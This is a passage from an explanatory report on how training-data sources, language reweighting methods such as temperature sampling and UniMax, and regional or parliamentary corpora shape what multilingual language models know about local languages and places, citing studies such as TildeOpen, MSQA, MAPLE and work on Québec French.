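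*MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes all of its text as coming from local news sources, but the outlets it lists are not all local. The Dholuo text came from Ramogi FM, a Kenyan radio station that broadcasts in the language. The Swahili text came from the Swahili service of Voice of America, which the United States government funds to broadcast abroad. Such a service has good reason to report on the United States, France and China, the countries that Faisal and colleagues found well represented.

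The location of an outlet's headquarters is only part of the explanation. The Igbo text came from the BBC, yet Faisal and colleagues found its names centred on Nigeria. Most Igbo speakers live in Nigeria, so a foreign broadcaster that wants to reach them has to cover Nigerian news. Swahili speakers live in several countries, so a service for all of them may rely more on international stories. Dholuo and Swahili also differ in how many countries they are spoken in, so comparing their sections can't show how much of the gap the outlet caused. Before treating a publisher as local, a developer should look at whom it writes for and check a sample of its articles.

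Foreign broadcasters are convenient sources because they publish clean text in many languages. They supplied all the text for five of the ten languages in MasakhaNER. For Hausa, a later version of the dataset used local outlets instead and had more items. According to *HausaNLP* (2025), the first version had 2,720 items from Voice of America, while the second had 8,165 from Kano Focus and Freedom Radio, two news outlets in northern Nigeria.

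The Dholuo section of the dataset by Adelani and colleagues has only 921 sentences, compared with 3,006 for Swahili, and all of them are in the style of one radio station's news. A system trained on them may learn Kenyan names well and still struggle with novels, text messages or other stations' reports. Community collection also depends on unpaid work. Adelani and colleagues recruited native speakers from the same regions as the news sources, trained them, and held workshops for each language to settle disagreements. None of the annotators were paid, though all became co-authors. That arrangement is reasonable for a few thousand sentences, but hardly for the billions of words that a pretraining corpus needs.

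### Common Crawl's work with language communities

Adding publishers to Common Crawl would help far more developers than adding them to a single dataset, because many corpora draw on its archives. The organisation's director writes in *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) that its work increasingly focuses on languages that large web datasets tend to overlook. The update mentions language identification, data quality and support for under-represented languages, but doesn't give figures for how much text this work has added to the archives.

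Much of the work so far concerns recognising and processing text better, rather than finding new sites. It includes the CommonLID test and a tutorial on building corpora for under-represented languages. Two Common Crawl researchers helped teach the tutorial at a conference in Mallorca in May 2026. Common Crawl (2026) reports that it covered every stage from crawling to finished applications, with materials for more than ten languages. A Common Crawl researcher also worked on the third version of the HPLT corpus, which has 30 trillion tokens in about 200 languages. Better recognition can recover pages that earlier corpora lost or mislabelled, but only if the crawler reached them.

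Some communities collect text separately instead. Common Crawl's conference account describes Danish Dynaword, a corpus that companies, universities and government institutions keep adding to. These continuing contributions avoid a weakness of the BigScience catalogue, which depended on a few short sessions. Dynaword is openly licensed and has more than four times as many tokens as comparable Danish corpora. Another project gathered 30 billion words from Italian discussion boards because Italian has a fairly low share of Common Crawl. Discussion boards also supply conversational language that news and official text lack. However, Denmark and Italy have well-funded institutions and a great deal of text online, so the same approach would be harder to use for Kinyarwanda.

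### Temperature sampling

Reweighting needs no new sources. The usual method for languages is temperature sampling, in which a language's share of the training text is proportional to its share of the corpus raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = qᵢ^α / Σ qⱼ^α

Here qᵢ is the language's share of the corpus, pᵢ is its share of the training text, and the sum is over all the languages. The model trains on the languages in their original proportions when α is 1, and on equal shares of each when α is 0. The name comes from statistical physics, where a higher temperature makes a distribution more even. The temperature here is 1/α.

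Suppose a corpus is 90% language A, 9% language B and 1% language C. If α is 0.5, each share becomes its square root: 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.349, gives 70.3%, 22.2% and 7.4%. If the training text is as long as the corpus, it repeats everything in language C about seven times and leaves out almost a quarter of the text in language A. The table gives the results for several values of α.

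| α | Training shares of A / B / C | Passes over A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% / 9% / 1% | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.5 | 70% / 22% / 7% | 0.8 / 2.5 / 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 57% / 28% / 15% | 0.6 / 3.2 / 14.7 |
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.4 / 3.7 / 33.3 |

The number of passes over each language's text also depends on how long training runs. A developer who trains on half as much text needs half as many passes to keep each language's share the same.

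With real corpora, the repetition can be extreme. ROOTS has about 2,050 times as much English as Swahili. An α of 0.5 would reduce that ratio to 45 in training, but the model would also train on each Swahili document 45 times as often as on each English one.

Reweighting by language doesn't change the mix of countries within each language. If Spain supplies 43% of the Spanish documents, it will still supply 43% of them after a developer doubles the share of Spanish. A developer could apply the same formula to countries if enough documents have a reliable country label.

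### The harm of repetition, and limits on it

When a model first trains on a passage, much of what it learns, such as vocabulary and grammar, is useful elsewhere. On later passes, the model has less of this left to learn and increasingly memorises the passage itself. It may then repeat the passage word for word, which can expose personal information or infringe copyright, while its handling of new text in the language stops improving or gets worse. The extra passes also take computing time that the developer could have used to train on new text in other languages.

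Cleaning a small corpus matters more when a model will train on it repeatedly, because each pass reinforces the corpus's flaws. If a language-identification program has filled a Kinyarwanda corpus with pages in other languages, the model will train on those pages seven times in seven passes. If one religious publisher supplies most of a language's text, the model will learn that publisher's style and opinions more thoroughly with each pass.

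One remedy is to set a fixed limit on how many times each language's text can be repeated in training. UniMax, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, divides the training text among languages as equally as this limit allows. It starts with the language that has the least text and assigns it an equal share of the total. If filling that share would exceed the limit, the language gets only as much as the limit permits, and the rest is divided among the languages with more text.

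If the same three languages share 100 units of training text, with a limit of four passes over each language's data, an equal split would give each language 33.3 units. C has only one unit of text, so it gets four. Splitting the remaining 96 equally would give A and B 48 each, but B has only nine units of text, so it gets 36 and A gets 60. Compared with temperature sampling at 0.5, this gives B more and C less. A low limit protects against memorisation of the scarcest text, but it also restricts how much reweighting can help speakers of the languages with the least text.

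### TildeOpen

TildeOpen, a 2026 model from the Latvian company Tilde, combines a limit on repetition with a planned order of training. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) aimed to support 34 European languages and to treat 17 of them equally, most of them from central and eastern Europe. They argue that earlier European models mainly reduced the share of English without doing much for smaller languages. In EuroLLM, for example, English made up about half of the training data, five large western European languages together made up 27%, and all other European languages except Russian together made up 9%.

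The team took most of its text from existing web corpora, then checked the 300 most frequent web domains for each language and blocked those with unsafe, machine-translated or otherwise poor text, along with Russian state propaganda. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often split the same sentence into several times as many tokens in a smaller language as in a larger one, so the same number of tokens can hold less content in the smaller language. The team therefore changed the mix of languages in its tokenizer's own training data until the 17 main languages needed similar numbers of tokens for the same content.

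They then repeated the text of smaller languages up to 2.5 times. This is below the three or four repetitions at which the risk of memorisation rises, according to earlier research they cite. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | Different tokens (billions) | Repetition factor | Tokens in training (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0.3 | 2.30 | 0.6 |
| Maltese | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.1 |
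| Icelandic | 1.7 | 2.24 | 3.9 |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 2.35 | 22.9 |
| Estonian | 15.4 | 1.70 | 26.1 |
| Swedish | 26.1 | 1 | 26.1 |
| German | 176.6 | 1 | 176.6 |
| English | 397.4 | 1 | 397.4 |

Repetition brought Estonian level with Swedish, but it added only about 6% to the training text, and English still had 17 times as many tokens as Latvian. The team therefore also changed the order in which the model saw the text, an approach known as curriculum learning. The languages had equal shares for the first 7.5% of training. For the next 67.5%, their shares were closer to the amount of text available in each, which let the model use the large supply in languages such as German. Equal shares returned for the last 25%. This schedule shifts scarce text from the middle of training to the start and end, without increasing the total for any language.

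Even this schedule can't give the smallest languages an equal share. An even split of the 650 billion tokens in the two balanced phases would give each of the 34 languages about 19 billion, but Irish had 0.6 billion for the whole of training. Irish, Maltese and Icelandic were not among the 17 languages the team aimed to treat equally.

Bergmanis and colleagues checked for memorisation by giving the model the first half of each of 965 training documents and comparing its continuations with the originals. Most were clearly different. The team flagged 51 as similar, mainly computer code and pairs of translated texts, which are more predictable than ordinary prose. One was an Estonian medical document that appeared three times in the Estonian data, twice in the translated pairs and again in other languages. Because the corpus may contain several copies of a document, a model may see it more than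 2.5 times even with a limit of 2.5 passes.

The finished model, TildeOpen, wrote better in smaller languages than two others of similar size. Professional editors found fewer than one mistake per 100 words in its Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The sample was small, with about 2,700 words from TildeOpen and two editors for each language, but the difference was large. On a grammar test that covered 23 of the languages, TildeOpen scored 99.0%, and the other models scored between 95.7% and 96.7%.

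TildeOpen did less well on knowledge. On translated questions from the American test MMLU, it scored 59.9% and Gemma 2 scored 69.3%. On national school exams in their original languages, it scored 66.6%, above EuroLLM's 62.5% but below Gemma 2's 71.2%. This is roughly what one would expect from reweighting, since showing a model the same Latvian text more often can improve its Latvian without adding any new facts about Latvia. The results don't show how much the curriculum contributed, because the team compared TildeOpen with models that differ in size, data and tokenizer, not with a version of itself trained in the ordinary order.

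## Does changing the sources change what models know?

Changing the sources changes what a model learns, but the direct evidence comes mostly from small models. Tests of large commercial models have found wide gaps in performance between languages. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a gap comes from missing text. Researchers can measure this by training several models that differ only in their training text. This is expensive, so most such experiments use models with a few billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or fewer.

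### Local knowledge in recent models

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on local knowledge in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the 1,064 questions from sources such as Japan's national library, France's official legal database and regional forums, instead of translating questions from English. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time. Every model answered each question five times in the question's language. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 21 models tested, judged whether the responses contained the right answer.

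The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model answered correctly and the share it got right among those it attempted. Wrong answers and refusals to commit to an answer both lower the score. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | All 11 languages | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
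| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 62.1 | 67.8 | 59.0 | 43.9 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 30.8 | 11.3 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro-H | 44.3 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 39.8 | 55.7 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

Scores in different languages aren't directly comparable, because the Thai questions were easier and the Japanese ones harder. Comparing models on the same questions avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 scored 20 points higher than Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, in Japanese but 11 points lower in Chinese. Differences in difficulty can't explain that reversal. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, attribute such patterns to how much text from each place was in the models' training data. That is plausible, but they inferred it from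 the scores and couldn't inspect the data.

The two Claude models show why the inference is risky. Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 in Chinese, and Opus 4.7 scored 11.3. Greater caution is a more likely explanation than a change in sources, since Anthropic is unlikely to have removed most of the Chinese text from its training data between the two versions. Opus 4.7 avoided a definite answer in 38.8% of all its responses, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6, and its definite answers were right more often (64.5% against 58.5%).

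The scores probably also exaggerate how often models fail on ordinary questions, because the question writers could try their drafts on commercial models before submitting them, and the team then reviewed the questions that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao got right too often.

One result does suggest that sources matter. Chen and colleagues found English pages that directly supported the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. If a Thai funeral custom appears only in Thai sources, a developer can't teach it to a model by adding English text. In one comparison, asking the questions in English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5, so poor reading of the original language accounted for little of the failure.

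The team also compared two models on its 84 French questions. CroissantLLM, a model trained mainly on French and English, scored 13.1, while Qwen3-1.7B, a general multilingual model, scored 3.6. The model with more French text did better, but the difference amounts to about eight questions, and the models also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues call such results "trend evidence rather than controlled experiments".

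### Language skill and local knowledge

A model may know a fact and still answer wrongly because it handles the language of the question poorly. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing knowledge from poor language handling, using about 80 models and 13 languages. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions for each language. The general set came from an established test and needed no local knowledge. The local set came mostly from regional exams, and native speakers kept only questions about the local culture. The models answered both sets in English and in the local language.

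Raw percentages from the two sets aren't comparable because one set may be harder. The team therefore used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of a question, which the team assumed to be the same in both languages, and θ is a model's ability on one set of questions in one language. The team then calculated three gaps for each model and language:

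- general gap = θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)
- local gap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)
- knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

The general gap measures how much weaker a model is in the local language. Subtracting it from the local gap should leave any extra benefit of asking about a place in its own language. The table gives the averages, with languages grouped by how much digital text and data they have, from least to most.

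| Languages | General gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The models did worse in the local language than in English on both general questions and questions about local life, but the drop was much smaller for the local ones. With the average gaps for Telugu and Nepali, a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 41% chance in the local language if the question was general and 64% if it was local. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have local knowledge that their weak grasp of the language hides.

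The design may exaggerate this effect. The general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language, so each set compares original wording with a translation. A translation can lose a name or an idiom that makes the question easy. The original questions may also have been in the training data. Both problems would favour English on the general set and the local language on the local set, which would produce a positive knowledge gap even if models had no special access to local knowledge. Native speakers rejected poor translations, but models may still have seen the original questions.

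Differences between models are harder to attribute to translation, since all of them received the same translations. The average knowledge gap for Chinese was 1.44 among models from China and 0.74 among the others. For Arabic, it was 1.25 among models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 among the others. These comparisons rest on six Chinese models and two Emirati ones, whose developers may have trained them on more regional exam questions as well as more regional text. A model's origin still predicted its knowledge gap better than the amount of text available in the language did.

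A developer who misreads the cause of a low score may choose the wrong sources. If a model answers questions about Hyderabad badly in Telugu but well in English, it needs more Telugu text on any subject, and temperature sampling of existing text might be enough. If it fails in both languages, it probably needs sources about Hyderabad.

Results from five models, each adapted to one language, suggest that extra text can help in either way. All five answered local questions better in that language than in English. The Greek and Polish models had larger knowledge gaps than the average for general models, while the Persian and Arabic models had slightly smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues think the Persian and Arabic models gained mainly in language skill.

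### News from four continents

*MAPLE* tested the effect of geography directly by comparing models trained from scratch on English-language news from 18 countries. Some were trained on news from only one continent, and all were trained on 41.9 billion tokens. The researchers then measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token in text outside its training data. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

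Each model consistently had lower perplexity on news from the continent it was trained on than on news from the others. The language, type and amount of text were the same, so the difference must come from where the news was published. But perplexity doesn't show what a model learned, which could include names, local vocabulary and newspapers' house styles as well as facts.

The main experiment tested whether labels showing where an article comes from help a model use what it has learned. The researchers trained pairs of models on identical articles from all four continents, but one model in each pair also saw the web address, country and continent at the top of every article. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, which was in the prompt but not in the question itself. For example, the office that publishes census results is the Department of Census and Statistics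 in Sri Lanka and the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner in India. A model passed only if it preferred the Sri Lankan office when the country in the prompt was Sri Lanka and the Indian one when it was India.

| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The labels helped at both sizes, and slightly more in the larger model. Adding them takes developers little extra work, since web crawls already record the address of every page. But moving from 1 to 3 billion parameters helped far more than the labels, and even the best model failed about three quarters of the pairs. Models trained with and without labels both received the country at test time, so the table shows only the effect of labels during training.

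The researchers also trained 1-billion-parameter models on news from three of the four continents to test whether labels could make up for missing text. Leaving out any continent raised perplexity on news from that continent and on the combined test, with or without labels. A label can help a model choose between the Sri Lankan and Indian census offices if both appear in its training text, but it can't supply information about an office that is missing from that text. Leaving out America did the least damage, perhaps because much of its news resembled news from elsewhere.

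The experiment used only English text. Its "America" consisted of the United States, Canada and Jamaica, with no text from Latin America, and its "Europe" consisted of the United Kingdom and Ireland. The researchers used only perplexity to measure the effect of leaving out a continent, so the experiment doesn't show how many factual questions about that continent the model would then get wrong.

### Literature, forums and Québec French

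Most developers can't train a model from scratch for one region, but they can use continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on more raw text. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026) uses this method to study which kinds of text from Québec improve a model's understanding of Québec French. Its data comprised 86.7 million tokens from nine sources. The formal sources were out-of-copyright literature, Wikipedia articles about Québec and a newspaper. The informal ones were mainly web forums, with some social media, video comments and transcribed speech.

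Nearly every run used exactly 30 million tokens, so the sources could vary while the amount of text stayed the same. In the main test, models chose the meaning of each of 4,633 regional expressions from ten options. The team ran its most detailed comparisons on CroissantLLM because that model gained most from the training. The table gives CroissantLLM's scores, out of 100, on this test and on a standard French reading comprehension test.

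| Additional training text | Regional expressions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 56.2 |
| Formal only | 35.7 | 37.7 |
| Half formal, half informal | 33.7 | 40.8 |
| The same half-and-half mix, with 60 million tokens | 33.8 | 43.5 |
| Informal only | 28.2 | 38.9 |
| All sources | 33.7 | 40.5 |
| All except literature | 28.3 | 35.2 |
| All except Wikipedia | 33.8 | 40.3 |
| All except news | 34.8 | 45.8 |
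| All except forums and social media | 34.9 | 41.9 |

Doubling the amount of mixed text added only 0.1 points, while replacing the informal half with formal text added 2. Using all sources raised the score by 6.2 points, but without literature the gain was only 0.8. Leaving out Wikipedia made no real difference, although it supplied twice as much of the corpus as literature did.

Even text from the right place could do harm. Training on informal Québec text alone lowered the scores of eight of the study's nine models on a test of Québec expressions, with an average drop of about 4 points across all nine. It also raised all nine models' scores on a similar test of standard French expressions, by about 5 points. A developer who had only the standard French test would have thought the training was working. Country labels alone are therefore a poor guide to which text to add, because a forum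 post and a novel from Québec can have very different effects.

The value of literature may depend on the test. Khan and colleagues suggest that older literary works contain more of the traditional expressions covered by the test, though they haven't checked this. Forums might be more useful for a test of current slang, so the ranking of sources could change with the audience a developer wants to serve.

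CroissantLLM's results also show that text in the right language may come from the wrong country for a given purpose. The model did much better than a Qwen model of similar size on the French questions by Chen and colleagues, but before the extra training it scored lower on Québec expressions than an even smaller Qwen model (27.5 against 30.2).

Training on formal text made CroissantLLM much worse at reading comprehension, and its score fell from 56.2 to 37.7. The test has only 178 yes-or-no questions. A model that always gave the same answer would score a third or slightly more, so the training may have pushed CroissantLLM towards one answer.

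Khan and colleagues undid part of the damage by mixing in standard French, a technique known as replay. When standard French made up half of the training text, reading comprehension recovered from 40.8 to 50.1 and the score for regional expressions stayed at about 33.7. But the model's score for judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 50.8 to 43.1. The average over four general French tests barely moved, which hid both changes.

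Perplexity was also misleading. Removing literature gave CroissantLLM its best perplexity on Québec text, 10.5 instead of 15.9, but almost the worst understanding of Québec expressions among the trained versions. The team attributes the better perplexity to the test text being easier to predict once literature was left out. *MAPLE* is less prone to this problem because it tested its models on the same articles. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether new sources have taught a model about a region should ask it questions about that region.

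### Cultural content after pretraining

After pretraining, chatbot developers train the model on instructions with suitable replies, on examples of better and worse answers, and often on worked solutions to reasoning problems. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined how much cultural content the data contains at each stage, using a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. An item counted as cultural if it involved a society's knowledge, customs, preferences or biases, or culturally specific things such as foods and holidays.

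| Dataset | Use | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 12.1% |
| Aya | Instructions | 68.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Better and worse answers | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | People's conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

The drop after pretraining is probably smaller than it looks. The team labelled whole documents in CulturaX but only the users' side of the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention a holiday or a local dish. For most languages, it also sampled 10,000 documents each, regardless of the language's size, so 65% is not an estimate for CulturaX as a whole. The three human annotators also often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect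 agreement.

Comparing Aya with Dolci Instruct avoids the first problem, because the team labelled only the prompts in both. The two datasets cover a similar number of languages (109 and 114), but Aya's share of cultural content is more than five times Dolci's. People from many language communities wrote Aya's prompts, including one about the Baisakh Purnima festival and why people visit Lumbini. Dolci combines existing datasets with machine-generated text, and about 42% of the sampled items were mathematics. The collection method can therefore matter more than the number of languages a dataset covers.

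Sahu and colleagues also added languages to each dataset one at a time, starting with the largest. The number of places in the cultural content kept rising, but its share of the data soon stopped growing. Translated data, like the machine-translated web pages described earlier, may add a language without adding any places.

A low share of cultural content isn't always a fault, since algebra problems don't need any. ShareLM gives a rough idea of what people ask about, although its users volunteered their conversations and may not be typical. The share of cultural content in ShareLM was twice that in Dolci, which suggests that instruction data could include more without going beyond what users want.

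Sahu and colleagues then tested two ways of using their labels, both with Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model. In the first test, they took a version already trained to follow instructions and trained it further on only the cultural items in a translated version of Dolci, which made up 15% of that dataset. The model's score rose by only 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, and fell by 0.8 on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge. Its mathematics score fell by 5.0. Earlier researchers had better results with data they had collected specifically for its cultural content, which suggests that filtering a general dataset is a poor substitute for finding new sources.

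For the second test, the researchers started from a version without instruction training and used the whole dataset. They added labels for features such as the type of cultural content, the place and the task, then compared this model with one trained on the same data without labels. The labels raised the NormAd score by 8.0 points, to 73.4, and the score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by 6.0. The mathematics score didn't change, but the BLEnD score fell by 1.0. As in *MAPLE*, labels seem to have helped the model use what it had learned more than they added to its knowledge of daily life.

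### Regional text and practice questions

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, added new regional material late in pretraining, which is a more direct way to supply missing knowledge. They used a language model to search web corpora such as FineWeb-2 for high-quality pages whose apparent country of origin matched their language. For languages with little text, they had some of these pages rewritten or turned into questions. They also used a model to generate multiple-choice questions on a long list of regional topics.

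To test the material, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens and compared its scores on three regional tests with those of the model without the material.

| Test | Without regional data | With regional data |
|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE (exams from many regions) | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| IndoMMLU (Indonesia) | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| TurkishMMLU (Turkey) | 60.1 | 64.0 |

All three scores rose, but the experiment can't show how much the web pages contributed. The tests use multiple-choice questions, as did part of the new training data, so practice with the format could have raised the scores even if the model learned nothing new about Turkey. In a separate experiment, the team added translated science and mathematics data with no particular regional content, and the model's score on a general test in Turkish rose from 60.9 to 63.3. To find out what the regional sources added, the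 team needed to test the web pages and the generated questions separately.

The generated questions are also limited by the training data of the model that wrote them. If that data contained little about rural Indonesia, the questions would probably cover it poorly too.

### How much applies to larger models?

In the Québec study, the models that scored highest before the extra training gained the least from it. Training on formal text raised CroissantLLM's score on regional expressions by 8.2 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.4 and Qwen2.5 14B's by 2.2. Without the extra text, Qwen2.5 14B scored 39.1, higher than any of the adapted models. A developer who needed a model to interpret Québec expressions would have done better to choose a stronger model than to train a weak one on local text.

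Local text may still help large models. Khan and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. They warn that LoRA may underestimate the benefit for stronger models. They also used only 30 million tokens of text, equal to about 0.0006% of the 5.1 trillion on which Jiang and colleagues trained their finished models. Regional web pages made up 25% of the last 500 billion of those tokens, and generated regional questions made up almost 10%.

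A larger experiment in Portuguese suggests that a model's previous exposure to a language matters as well as its size. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) trained two versions of Llama 2 7B, whose original training data included very little Portuguese. They trained one on 100 billion tokens of general Portuguese web text, and the other on two passes over 10 billion tokens that classifiers had selected for educational or scientific content. On more than 40 Portuguese tasks, the general text raised the average score from 29.5 to 34.6, and the selected text raised it to 37.6 with a fifth of the computing.

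The model trained on the selected text also scored higher on tasks about Brazil (40.3 against 36.3). This suggests that filtering for educational content need not make a model worse at local subjects, at least those that appear in tests. The largest gains were in general knowledge and exams, where educational text would be expected to help most. A 1.1-billion-parameter model also scored higher on the Brazilian tasks when trained on the selected text (11.5 against 9.9), but its overall score was slightly lower than with the general text (13.7 against 14.4). Almeida and colleagues suggest that a small model has too little capacity to benefit fully from more selective data.

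None of these comparisons changed the training text of a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so applying their results to the largest models requires some inference. Those models were probably already trained on most of the easily available text in major languages, so another sample would add little. Rare local sources are more promising. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the four commercial models were among those that lost least when they switched from English to a local language. As language skill improves, a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to come from facts the models never learned.

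A large model can also search the web for facts missing from its training data. When Chen and colleagues gave several models the same search system, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5. A better search system might help more, but it would still depend on local sources being online where a search engine could find them.

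## Whom do official documents leave out?

Developers who need local sources often start with parliaments, ministries, courts and international bodies, because nearly every state has institutions that publish something. But these institutions mostly write formally and in official languages, so their documents leave out many languages and much of everyday speech.

### Why developers use official text

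Many parliaments have to publish their transcripts, and their recordings are often in the public domain. This avoids many of the copyright and privacy problems that come with recorded voices. Ljubešić, Rupnik and Koržinek (2024) used such material for languages with few alternatives in *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets*. Croatian has about 4 million speakers, but before their work it had no open dataset that matched recordings with transcripts. *ParlaSpeech 3.0* (Ljubešić, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a later release with 3,110 hours of Croatian debates.

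Text from official records is also easier to link to places than text from web pages, because a parliament names everyone who speaks and the speakers' biographies are public. Solberg and Ortiz (2022) could therefore list each speaker's birthplace, electoral district and dialect in *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus*.

Institutions with several official languages publish translations too, and developers match these sentence by sentence to train translation systems. Europarl, which draws on European Parliament debates since 1996, played a large part in developing machine translation between European languages. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) introduces a version called 21-EuroParl, which contains 72,234 sentences, each in 21 languages. It also identifies the speakers, more than a thousand people from 27 countries.

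The United Nations released its own corpus, which Ziemski, Junczys-Dowmunt and Pouliquen describe in *The United Nations Parallel Corpus v1.0*. It contains public-domain documents in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. About 86,000 documents have versions in all six languages that match sentence by sentence, and the English versions total 335 million tokens.

ParlaMint brings together debates from 29 national and regional parliaments in Europe, in a common format. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) used it to make ParlaCAP, an openly licensed dataset of 8 million speeches from 28 of those parliaments. Each speech comes with a policy topic and a machine translation into English.

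A single parliament can also supply a great deal of text. Goldin, Howell and colleagues (2024) collected records of the Israeli parliament in *The Knesset Corpus*. *Speech in the British Hansard* (Alexander, 2023) describes a corpus made from Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

| Corpus | Languages | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-EuroParl | 21 | 2009–2011 | 40 million words |
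| United Nations Parallel Corpus | 6 | 1990–2014 | 799,276 documents |
| ParlaMint 4.1 | More than 20 | Mostly 2015–2022 | 1.2 billion words |
| Knesset Corpus | Hebrew | 1992–2022 | 385 million tokens |
| Hansard Corpus | English | 1803–2005 | 1.6 billion words |

The Knesset Corpus is about 25 times the size of the largest Hebrew news collection that Goldin and colleagues list. But parliamentary corpora are small by the standards of pretraining. FineWeb-2 has 589 billion words of Russian alone, while each ParlaMint corpus has between 9 and 126 million. Parliamentary text can noticeably change a pretraining corpus only in languages that have little other text.

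### Languages without official status

The United Nations has six official languages and the European Union has 24, out of several thousand in the world. Swahili is not an official language of the United Nations, so a report on Tanzania in the UN corpus can add facts about the country but no Swahili text. Coverage varies even among the six UN languages. The corpus has 149,741 pairs of matching documents in English and French, but 91,028 in English and Chinese.

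Official status doesn't guarantee much text either. Lerner and Yvon started from a database of 191,921 European Parliament speeches, with translations into up to 23 languages, but left out Croatian and Maltese because the database hardly covered them. Croatian became an official EU language only in 2013. The Union supported Maltese and Irish only partially until recently, probably because it lacked trained translators and interpreters. The developers of TildeOpen, the European model described earlier, also found particularly little text in Irish and Maltese, so the parliament's translations were scarce for languages that needed them most.

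Lerner and Yvon ran a language-identification program on the translations in the database and found that many were untranslated copies of the original speech. Only 37,799 speeches, about a fifth of the total, existed in all 21 remaining languages.

National parliaments add languages that international bodies don't use, but they can still leave out minorities. The Danish parliament has members from Greenland and the Faroe Islands, which have their own languages, but its official language is Danish, so its records contain little, if any, Greenlandic. Regional parliaments can help, and ParlaMint includes those of Catalonia, Galicia and the Basque Country, but most minority languages don't have a parliament of their own.

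### What editors change

The UK Parliament describes Hansard as a "substantially verbatim" report that leaves out repetitions and obvious mistakes. Alexander finds that only two features of Hansard's language have stayed the same since 1803: it has never been verbatim, and it is in formal English. Private publishers produced Hansard until 1909. The first, William Cobbett, compiled it from newspaper accounts and texts that members sent in, without employing reporters. Some of the early text presented as speech in the corpus is therefore closer to journalism.

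Modern editors of parliamentary transcripts change speakers' language as well as tidying up hesitations. *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn, 2015) quotes a study of Hansard which found that editors change words and grammar "towards more conservative and formal variants". In Finland, Voutilainen found that editors alter sounds, word forms and sentence structure. Dialects often differ in these features, so standardising them can hide where a speaker comes from.

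Danish editors may even reverse the meaning of a sentence if the speaker misspoke. *FT SPEECH* (Kirkedal, Stepanović and Plank, 2020) gives the invented example of a member who says "My uh party is against" a tax that the party supports. The editors would remove the "uh" and change "against" to "for". The transcript would then state the party's position correctly but no longer match what the member said.

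Deliberate removal of whole remarks is much rarer than routine editing, at least in Britain, and affects far less text. PSA Parliaments' *Unfit for Hansard* (2025) describes a case from 2008 in which the Speaker of the House of Commons struck out a vulgar interjection, partly because Hansard had attributed it to the wrong member. The same swear word appears in the records of other debates.

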